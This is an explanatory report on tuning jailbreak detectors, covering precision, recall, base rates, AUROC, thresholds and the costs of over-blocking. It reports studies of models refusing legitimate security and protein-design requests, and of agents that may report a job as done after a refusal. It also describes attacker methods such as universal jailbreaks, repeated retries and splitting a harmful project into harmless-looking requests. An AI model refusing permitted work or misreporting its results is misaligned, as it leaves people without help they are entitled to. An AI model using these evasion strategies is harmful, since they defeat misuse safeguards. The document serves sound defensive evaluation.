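# Precision versus recall in jailbreak detectors, and the over-blocking cost of tuning for recall

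## What does a jailbreak detector decide, and what do precision and recall measure?

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets an AI model to produce content its safeguards exist to prevent, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Companies train their language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to refuse such requests, but the training leaves gaps. In a test reported in Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's Claude model blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts by itself, and more than 95% when separate classifiers screened its inputs and outputs.

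A jailbreak detector is a classifier that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange for harm. If the score passes a set threshold, the detector flags the text, and the operator's system can block it. Some detectors, called guard models, are language models trained to judge text. Others, called probes, are small classifiers that use the numbers the protected model computes internally as it processes a conversation.

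A detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless exchange, which is a false alarm (or false positive), or fail to flag a harmful one, which is a miss (or false negative). Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, so false alarms lower it. Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags, so misses lower it.

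"Harmful" here means whatever the operator's policy forbids. Anthropic trains its classifiers using a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

### Where the detector sits

An input detector scores the prompt before the model answers, so it can stop a harmful exchange before it starts, but it has to judge without seeing the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity that contains nothing to justify a flag, but whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

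An output detector scores the model's answer. If it waits for the complete text, the user may read harmful content before the check finishes, or has to wait if the system holds the text back. A streaming output detector avoids both problems by scoring the answer as the model writes it, token by token (tokens are the word fragments in which language models write). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that permanently stops the answer as soon as one token's score exceeds the threshold. An 800-token answer therefore gives the detector 800 chances to raise a false alarm.

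Developers therefore add rules to limit false alarms from isolated high scores. HaloGuard 2.0 fires when a single token scores at least 0.975, or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The detector can also fire too early or too late. It can cut off an opening that would have stayed harmless, because half a sentence about how to synthesise a compound might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. It can also fire correctly but only after the harmful passage has reached the user.

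An exchange detector judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's earlier pair of input and output detectors with an exchange detector, because some answers look harmless until they are read with the question. They then paid testers to attack both systems. Against the older pair, 13 serious attacks succeeded in 695,000 queries, compared with 2 in 226,000 against the exchange detector, which is about half the rate. The exchange detector used roughly 50% more compute. Testers also found four universal jailbreaks (single strategies that worked on every forbidden question in the test) against the older pair and one against the exchange detector.

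The operator chooses what happens after a flag. The system can refuse, end the answer, pass the exchange to a human reviewer, or fall back, which means sending the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a narrow set of higher-risk requests either falls back or is blocked. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a flag from the lightweight first detector only sends the exchange to a stronger second one. The first detector escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

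### Three meanings of "positive"

A "positive" is the thing a detector looks for. For a jailbreak detector, that can mean an attempted jailbreak, a harmful request or a harmful output, and any of these can occur without the others.

| Exchange | Attempted jailbreak? | Harmful request? | Harmful output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for weapon instructions; the model declines | No | Yes | No |
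| Same request inside a jailbreak; the model declines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same request inside a jailbreak; the model complies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless request phrased like a jailbreak; the model answers | Depends on the definition | No | No |
| Ordinary question; the answer drifts into dangerous instructions | No | No | Yes |

A failed attack is a positive if the detector is meant to catch attempts and a negative if it is meant to catch harmful outputs. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security, privacy and misuse, uses a separate written test for each. An input counts as a jailbreak if it tries to bypass safeguards to obtain unsafe content. Text counts as harmful if it gives substantive help towards harm, and a refusal does not count.

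The *WildGuard* test set, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) assembled for an early guard model, shows how far the counts diverge. It has 796 jailbreak-style prompts, 810 harmful prompts and 299 harmful responses. Of the jailbreak-style prompts, 455 ask for nothing harmful. These are positives if the label depends on style and negatives if it depends on aim, so the fourth row of the table has no settled answer.

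A detector's precision can depend heavily on whether its target is all jailbreak attempts or only successful ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 answers that a model gave under jailbreak attack, none of them a refusal. Human judges counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. A detector that flagged all 330 would have a precision of 100% if the target is attempts, and 22% if it is only successful attacks.

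*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that draw on a model's internal signals, and it defines its true-positive rate as the share of attack prompts detected. It does not treat this rate as a measure of harmful outputs prevented, because its audit found that the available labels did not reliably track real harm. A recall of 90% in such a study therefore does not show how much harm the detector stops.

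Even a detector built to judge answers may in practice judge prompts. Lenin and colleagues gave an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, so the prompt could not help it tell them apart. It got 13.9% of the pairs right. Nearly every harmful answer in its training data was harmful from the first token, so the detector could usually predict the label from the prompt alone, and it had learned to do so.

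From here on, unless a study defines the term differently, a positive is a harmful exchange, meaning one whose prompt and answer, taken together, contain content that the policy forbids.

### Precision and recall in 1,000 exchanges

In an invented example, a detector scores 1,000 exchanges from 0 to 1 and flags any that score above 0.5. Twenty of the exchanges are harmful, so the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is 2%.

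| | Harmful (20) | Harmless (980) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (40)** | 16 caught (true positives) | 24 false alarms (false positives) |
| **Let through (960)** | 4 misses (false negatives) | 956 correctly passed (true negatives) |

- Precision = 16 / (16 + 24) = 40%
- Recall = 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%
- False-positive rate = 24 / (24 + 956) = 2.4%

The false-positive rate, which is easy to confuse with precision, is the share of harmless exchanges that the detector flags. Here the detector flags only one harmless exchange in 41, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. With the same detector and threshold, precision would be even lower on traffic with a smaller share of harmful exchanges, which is one reason benchmark scores can mislead.

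Now move the threshold:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 980 | 80% | 60% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 16 of 20 | 24 of 980 | 40% | 80% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 19 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16% | 95% | 10% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of recall and false-positive rate that a given threshold produces. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls, since harmless exchanges are more common among the lower scores. Each extra catch also brings more false alarms as the threshold drops. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 catches four more harmful exchanges and adds 21 false alarms, about five per catch. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 catches three more and adds 74 false alarms, about 25 per catch. An operator who mainly wants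 to avoid misses picks a threshold near the bottom of the table, which is recall-first tuning, and one who mainly wants to avoid false alarms picks a threshold near the top, which is precision-first tuning.

Many operators start from a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate they will tolerate, and accept the recall that results. Tehabsim and colleagues score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only the budgeted share, 5% or 1%, scores above it. In the invented example, a 5% budget allows the 0.5 threshold. A 1% budget allows only the top row of the three, where the detector misses eight in every 20 harmful exchanges.

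Some detectors come with two operating points built in. The guard models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a detector that checks answers sentence by sentence and has two similar settings, a strict one for early intervention and a loose one for fewer false alarms.

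Neither strict nor loose mode is better on every dataset, because datasets label borderline prompts differently. The Qwen report contrasts a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets a doubtful prompt through on the assumption that the model will answer it safely, with a "prevent-at-source" approach, which blocks it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. On a dataset with strict labels, the largest Qwen guard model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On one with permissive labels, it has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

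Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when positives are rare. In the example, the detector at 0.5 is 97.2% accurate, while a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate. In Mu's results, one automated judge of jailbreak success was 85.5% accurate on the 330 answers, with a precision of 64.7%. Its scores correspond to catching 55 of the 73 successful jailbreaks and wrongly counting 30 of the 257 failures as successes. A judge that called every attack a failure would have been 78% accurate.

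### Over-blocking and over-refusal

A harmless request can go unanswered because a separate detector stops the exchange (over-blocking) or because the model itself declines (over-refusal). According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention ends the answer with a machine-readable refusal code, whereas the model's own refusal comes as ordinary text. Raising the detector's threshold reduces over-blocking but does not fix a model that has learned to decline too much.

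A harm detector does not detect over-refusal either. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A helpful reply and a refusal to give instructions for violence are both harmless, so a detector that scores only harm passes both. Rao and colleagues use this example to explain why they labeled refusal separately.

The literature often mixes the terms. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that includes 18 guard models, calls a guard model's high false-positive rate over-refusal, and Anthropic's 2025 announcement uses the word for harmless content that its classifiers wrongly flag. "Refusal rate" is also ambiguous. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is the share of all traffic the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a false-positive rate.

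### Why the two targets pull apart

There is a tradeoff between precision and recall because the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap. For example, a chemistry student and a would-be poisoner can ask questions in nearly the same words. Because of this overlap, no threshold can catch every harmful exchange without also flagging some harmless ones.

Where to set the threshold depends first on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do. The report then covers how reliable benchmark scores are on real traffic, how to set the threshold, and how detectors have performed when their developers put recall first. It also covers how training with an asymmetric penalty, which penalizes one kind of error more than the other, shifts a detector's balance between precision and recall, and what happens to a model trained on a detector's verdicts. The final topics are whether developers can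 reduce false alarms without missing more jailbreaks, and when to prioritize precision or recall.

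## What does a miss cost, and what does a false alarm cost?

The harm a miss does depends first on what the user wanted. Letting through an offensive joke may hurt someone's feelings, while letting through working instructions for a chemical weapon may contribute to deaths, if the reader can follow them and could not have found them elsewhere. Even a single category of harm varies by setting. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen et al., 2025) tested 19 guard models on rules drawn from real policies in eight fields, and notes that a privacy violation means one thing on social media and another in a personnel department. The guard model WildGuard caught 88% of violations in the test's online-community material and 50% of those involving generated code. An overall recall figure therefore combines nearly harmless misses with very harmful ones.

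A miss also does no harm if the model declines the request anyway. A commenter on the forum post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argued that the number to track is recall on very harmful questions that the model answers, at a very low false-positive rate on real traffic.

A miss can also have consequences for the operator, and they may bear little relation to the harm. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer, as Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded at the time. The company understood that a reported jailbreak had prompted the order. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's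 report, disputed that there had been a miss at all. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to repair insecure code, which defenders need such a model to do.

### Universal jailbreaks and the step model

The worst kind of miss is one that an attacker can repeat at will. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because they could help an amateur do something that normally takes an expert. Amateurs cannot check what the model tells them, so they need reliable answers, and they need them for nearly every question the project raises, in enough detail to act on.

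An appendix to the same paper turns this reasoning into a simple model. A process has N steps, and the attacker must get every one of them right. At each step the attacker succeeds 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unrestricted model would give, 50% of the time with half that detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. Sharma and colleagues took the performance of the best attacker in their paid testing programme and assumed that the detectors let this person have full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The chance of getting one step right is then

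0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77

compared with 0.95 when no detector stands in the way. The model treats the steps as independent, so the chance of completing the whole process is 0.77 or 0.95 multiplied by itself N times.

| Steps (N) | No useful answers | With detectors | Without detectors | Reduction from detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 77% | 95% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | about 1 in 3 million | 27% | 77% | 2.9-fold |
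| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 7.3% | 60% | 8.2-fold |

The detectors hardly matter for a single question, but their value grows with the length of the process. At 50 steps, this arithmetic gives a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues, who sampled from the model, report a median of about 100,000-fold. By the same numbers, an attacker who gets full answers to five of ten steps and nothing on the other five finishes about once in four million attempts, so a jailbreak that works on only some questions is much less dangerous than one that works on all of them.

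Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and its results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. The 0.77 probably overstates a typical attacker's success, since it comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who also got feedback on which of their answers had passed. But the prototype the participants attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the figure does not apply to a detector that many operators would deploy.

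The assumption that all steps are equally hard is also wrong. In the testing programme, the most resistant of the ten questions was jailbroken in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Suppose nine steps each have a success rate of 0.85 and one has 0.05. The average is 0.77, but the chance of finishing all ten is 1.2%, compared with 7.3% if every step had the average rate. A detector that reliably protects one indispensable step can therefore do more good than its average recall suggests.

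But real people recover from mistakes. If the attacker can repeat each failed step once, the chance of success per step rises from 0.77 to 0.947, and the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 7.3% to 58%, which removes most of the protection. Retrying only helps someone who can tell which step failed, and amateurs often cannot.

### Retries and account bans

Attackers can also retry against the detector. If it catches each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − r^k. With a recall of 95% and 20 attempts, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% at 14 attempts with 95% recall, 69 with 99%, and 693 with 99.9%. The last few points of recall therefore protect far more against a persistent attacker than against a casual one.

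Real attempts are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of getting through. Someone who sends nearly the same text 20 times will get nearly the same score each time, so the calculation overstates their chance. In the extreme case, a detector with 95% recall could always catch 95% of attack types and never catch the rest. An attacker who knows only one type would then have a 5% chance, however many times they tried. The calculation understates the danger when attackers learn from failures, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first. It also covers only the first success, although a method that has worked once may keep working.

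In the testing programme that Sharma and colleagues ran, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a model into answering ten questions. At least four times for each question, they got an answer with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's. None of the 113 reports contained a method that worked on all ten questions.

Operators can make retries harder by restricting the account as well as blocking the exchange. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and then bans the account. Identity checks make it hard for the user to open another. Suppose, for illustration, that the ban comes at the third flag. With 95% recall, the attacker's chance of success is 14%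 per account, and it takes seven accounts to match the odds of 20 attempts without a ban.

Clymer and colleagues measure how much time bans add for an attacker. One test team attacks the safeguards while the developer leaves its accounts open and tells the team when it would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and the developer adds that time for every ban. The developer then compares the total with an estimate of how long novices would be willing to persist. A detector with imperfect recall can pass this test if most novices would give up before that much time had passed.

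*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that defences like bans assume a stable identifier, such as an account, and suggests that providers may want to make throwaway identities harder to obtain. It also notes that attackers can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. A detector that judges one exchange at a time would miss this, but a record of the whole account might show the pattern.

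Account bans also make false alarms more harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a rule that bans at the third flag would ban an innocent user after about 300 exchanges on average. People who work close to a forbidden topic would be banned much sooner, so an operator that bans accounts needs someone to review the flags before a ban.

### Broken tasks and the people who bear the false alarms

A single false alarm in a chat usually does little harm, because the user can reword the question or look elsewhere. It does much more harm when the user is an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes protein-design pipelines in which a language model directs a chain of specialised tools, and a refusal at any step ends the run. It cites an earlier test of such a workflow in which three of six leading models refused every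 task.

Repeated checks work against honest users because an agent must get through many steps without a false alarm. If a detector checks 200 steps in a task and the false alarms are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step would interrupt 18% of harmless runs, and a rate of 1% would interrupt 87%. In practice the interruptions would cluster, with agents on sensitive subjects stopping repeatedly while others never stopped.

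*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) also warns that refusals may make computer security agents fail silently. A human defender can reword a refused question or fall back on manual methods, but an agent may report the job as done while a compromised machine remains exposed.

Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from people in a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker uses them), 34.3% for malware analysis, and zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

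Telling the model that the work was authorised made it more likely to refuse. Prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team had a refusal rate of 21.8%, against 11.6% for those that did not. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused prompts, the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. That distrust is reasonable in a system that cannot check the claim, but it leads to more refusals for people who are telling the truth.

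The models are old by now, and the comparison by vocabulary is weaker than it looks, because prompts that mention exploits also tend to come from the more sensitive tasks. But Sharma and colleagues also found an uneven burden when they tested an improved version of their chemical-weapons detectors. Refusals on general traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The average over all traffic can therefore look tolerable even when chemists are refused much more often than everyone else.

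### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Most measurements of false alarms count refusals from the whole system, so they mix over-refusal by the model with over-blocking by a detector. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large benchmark of this kind, and its prompts were generated automatically. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five harmless prompts that still sounded dangerous. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 safe prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts to check for models that answer everything.

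Cui and colleagues ran 32 models on these sets and compared how often each refused harmful prompts with how often it refused the hard safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order. Models that refused more harmful prompts therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too. On the full set of safe prompts, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 73% and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refused 49%. Newer models generally refused fewer.

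These results are now dated, and the hard subset overstates how often models refuse in everyday use because the researchers chose prompts that had already caused refusals. The correlation also comes from 32 models as their developers happened to train them, so it does not establish that one rate must rise with the other.

Later work shows refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together during training. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless prompts that sounded harmful rose above 20%. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, also trace false refusals to surface wording, as in a question about how to blow up a balloon.

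How much over-refusal a benchmark finds depends on how close its prompts are to the line between answering and refusing, so a model has no single over-refusal rate that an operator could look up. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced MORBench, a successor to OR-Bench that uses models' internal representations to select prompts near that line. Average refusal rates were much higher than on OR-Bench. Llama 2 models, which had refused relatively little on OR-Bench, refused far more on MORBench, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate changed less.

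Weidener and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using matched prompts. RefusalBench has 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. The first target is a harmless human protein, the second comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the third comes from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls (the "dual-use" tier). In May 2026, they put each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. Refusal rates across the models ranged from under 1% to about 95% on the same prompts.

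The models that refused most often were not always the best at telling dual-use prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, which is a model's refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, but ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts, so its extra refusals brought no benefit on this test. Three models refused only one of 75 attempts at plainly harmful requests, so their willingness to help with harmless ones is little evidence of good judgement.

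One weakness of the measure is that the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, so it is debatable whether a good system should refuse them. The results also don't separate the models' behavior from that of the systems around them. All the Anthropic models' refusals on the plainly harmful set were returned as content filtering by the provider's system, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the Anthropic pattern more to how the models were accessed than to the models.

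### How people react to a refusal

The wording of a refusal affects how much a false alarm harms the user's experience. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to put prepared questions to chatbots, and gave them either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. The chatbot replied with a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer or a full answer. Participants rated each exchange immediately on scales covering helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the system again, giving 3,840 ratings in total.

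People liked every kind of refusal less than a full answer, and they liked flat refusals least. Partial answers, which gave general information without actionable details, lowered positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations and redirections fell in between, with explanations slightly ahead, especially on transparency. Whether people had a harmless or a malicious reason for asking made almost no difference overall. They preferred full answers even when their reason was malicious, so an operator cannot use user satisfaction to decide what to allow.

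*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models decline requests, cites similar evidence. In a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. The paper also cites 2026 work on mental-health support, where a refusal can affect a continuing relationship as well as a single exchange.

There are two reasons to be careful with the advice to give partial answers. First, Zheng and colleagues define them as deliberately vague replies that never admit to holding anything back. A user may like such a reply because they haven't noticed what is missing, and an agent may mistake it for a complete answer and build on it. Second, only the model can write a partial answer. A detector outside the model can stop the exchange or hand it to a weaker model, so the finding helps more with over-refusal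 than with over-blocking.

The claim that false alarms drive users to other tools is plausible, but this study is indirect evidence for it. The participants were playing roles in single exchanges, and saying they would not use a chatbot again is different from actually leaving.

### Do rare catastrophes outweigh everything else?

Dave Orr, whom Willison lists as Anthropic's Head of Safeguards, argued in an online comment on research into blocking dangerous biology prompts that researchers should report precision as well as recall. Anyone can block 100% of dangerous prompts by blocking all prompts, he wrote. He accepted that recall should be close to 100% for truly dangerous models and prompts. But he thought the models of the time gave little extra help with the prompts in question, so it was reasonable to give up some recall to avoid over-refusal. The research found that mundane prompts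 were never blocked, but this is weak reassurance because false alarms cluster on laboratory questions that fall between the mundane and the dangerous.

The opposing argument is that rare catastrophes outweigh any number of annoyances. Suppose a stricter detector adds ten million false alarms a year, each costing someone a dollar's worth of time, and cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000. The false alarms cost $10 million and the added safety is worth $100 million. If the detector cuts the chance by only one in a million, the added safety is worth $1 million, a tenth of what the false alarms cost. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on a probability nobody can observe directly.

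Estimating that probability means asking how much risk the model adds. Clymer and colleagues count only the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant available and the risk without it, and rely partly on expert judgement for the numbers. Orr's premise that the difference is small becomes harder to defend as models improve. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of virology knowledge on which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. Knowing the answers is not the same as being able to do the laboratory work, but the result makes a miss in virology more worrying than it used to be.

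The argument from catastrophe also leaves out the serious harm that some false alarms can do. A detector that stops a hospital's security team from analysing malware, or a laboratory from designing a treatment for a dangerous pathogen, can make a disaster more likely or more deadly. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can switch to unrestricted models, whereas defenders inside organisations have to use the restricted ones. An operator setting a threshold therefore has to count some catastrophic risk from false alarms as well as from misses. For weapons instructions, misses carry more of that risk. In computer security, the balance is much less clear because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender.

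## How well do benchmark scores predict behaviour on real traffic?

Published scores are at best a rough guide to how many misses and false alarms a detector will produce in use. They usually come from test sets in which harmful examples are common, but harmful exchanges are rare in most real traffic. The harmless examples also tend to come from a few public collections that differ from what users write, and some of the labels are wrong.

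### Precision when harm is rare

Precision depends on the base rate π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. Of all the exchanges that arrive, a share πR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is harmless and flagged. Precision is the harmful part of the flags:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If a service handles a million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful, a detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 95 of the 100. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags are right, so its precision is just under 9%.

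For half of the flags to be right, the detector could raise only 95 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Better recall barely helps, because a detector that caught all 100 harmful exchanges at the original false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 9.1%.

On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, the original detector would correctly flag 950 exchanges and wrongly flag one, for a precision of 99.9%. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a very poor predictor of precision in use. The next table gives precision at several base rates for a detector with 95% recall.

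| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

With recall this high, precision is about one half when the false-positive rate equals the base rate of harmful exchanges. Once harmful exchanges are much rarer than false positives, each further tenfold drop in the base rate cuts precision about tenfold.

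In a 2000 paper on intrusion detection, the automatic search for attacks on computer systems, Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022) revisits that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. He writes that the data-mining detectors of that period never became viable because their false alarm rates stayed too high, and that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low the rate must be.

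The precision of detectors that monitor AI agents also depends on how common attacks are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that search an agent's record of tool calls for signs of hijacking. One of them caught 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the others. Half the sessions in the test set were hijacked, so its precision was about 80%. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, it would be 0.4%. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

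Benchmarks for guard models have similar mixes of safe and unsafe examples. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts and 45% of the final responses are unsafe. The main score is F1, which changes with the base rate because it includes precision. The best guard model scored 91.2 on prompts. If its precision and recall were both 91.2%, its false-positive rate would be about 12%. On traffic with one harmful prompt in 10,000, fewer than one in 1,000 of its flags would be correct.

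Operators seldom know their base rate precisely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deepfakes, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also recommends checking only high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the cases examined. A two-stage detector similarly raises the base rate for its second stage. If the first stage sends 5.5% of traffic to the second and keeps nearly all the harmful exchanges, those exchanges are about 18 times as common there as in the traffic overall.

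### What AUROC hides

Many researchers avoid the base-rate problem by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no choice of threshold and does not change with the base rate, so results can be compared between test sets with different mixes of harmful and harmless examples.

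AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, but nobody would block traffic with a detector that flags 30% of harmless exchanges. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the score. Suppose detector A catches nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything above that. Its AUROC is 0.99. Detector B scores 60% of harmful examples above every harmless one, and scores the other 40% no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, B catches about 60% of harmful examples and A catches none.

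Tehabsim and colleagues found real detectors that behave much like this invented pair. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces (the directions in which training on it would push the model) with reference gradients.
- HiddenDetect looks for refusal-related signals in the model's hidden states.
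- A linear probe learns from 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts.

They added a baseline that checks perplexity, a measure of how improbable a prompt's wording is. The detectors ran on four small open models from 2023 and 2024 and were tested on twelve families of published jailbreaks. The table gives some results, with thresholds set on real users' prompts and recall averaged over the twelve families.

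| Detector and model | Mean AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK on Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe on Llama 2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Linear probe on Llama 3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| MTK on Llama 2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Perplexity check on Llama 2 | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The detector with the highest AUROC misses more than four in five attacks at the 1% budget. No internal detector catches more than 41.6% of attacks at that budget on any of the four models. On Llama 2, the perplexity check ranks prompts little better than chance overall, but it catches more attacks than MTK at the 1% budget because it reliably detects the few kinds of attack that contain garbled text.

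Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore a better guide for an operator, and it makes comparisons fairer, since any detector can catch more by flagging more. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared internal detectors with the models' own refusals. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Detectors applied just before the model began its reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. Part of this gap was an artefact, because the software that counted refusals searched for set phrases and missed refusals worded differently.

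### Thresholds that do not carry over

Recall measured at a 5% false-positive rate is informative only if the rate is also 5% on real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of curated instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed. The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

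Chance explains only a little of this. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so a true rate of up to about 9% would not be surprising, but most of the combinations exceeded that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold, because Dolly prompts score lower than real ones. For MTK and the probe, some of the harmless reference examples had also come from Dolly.

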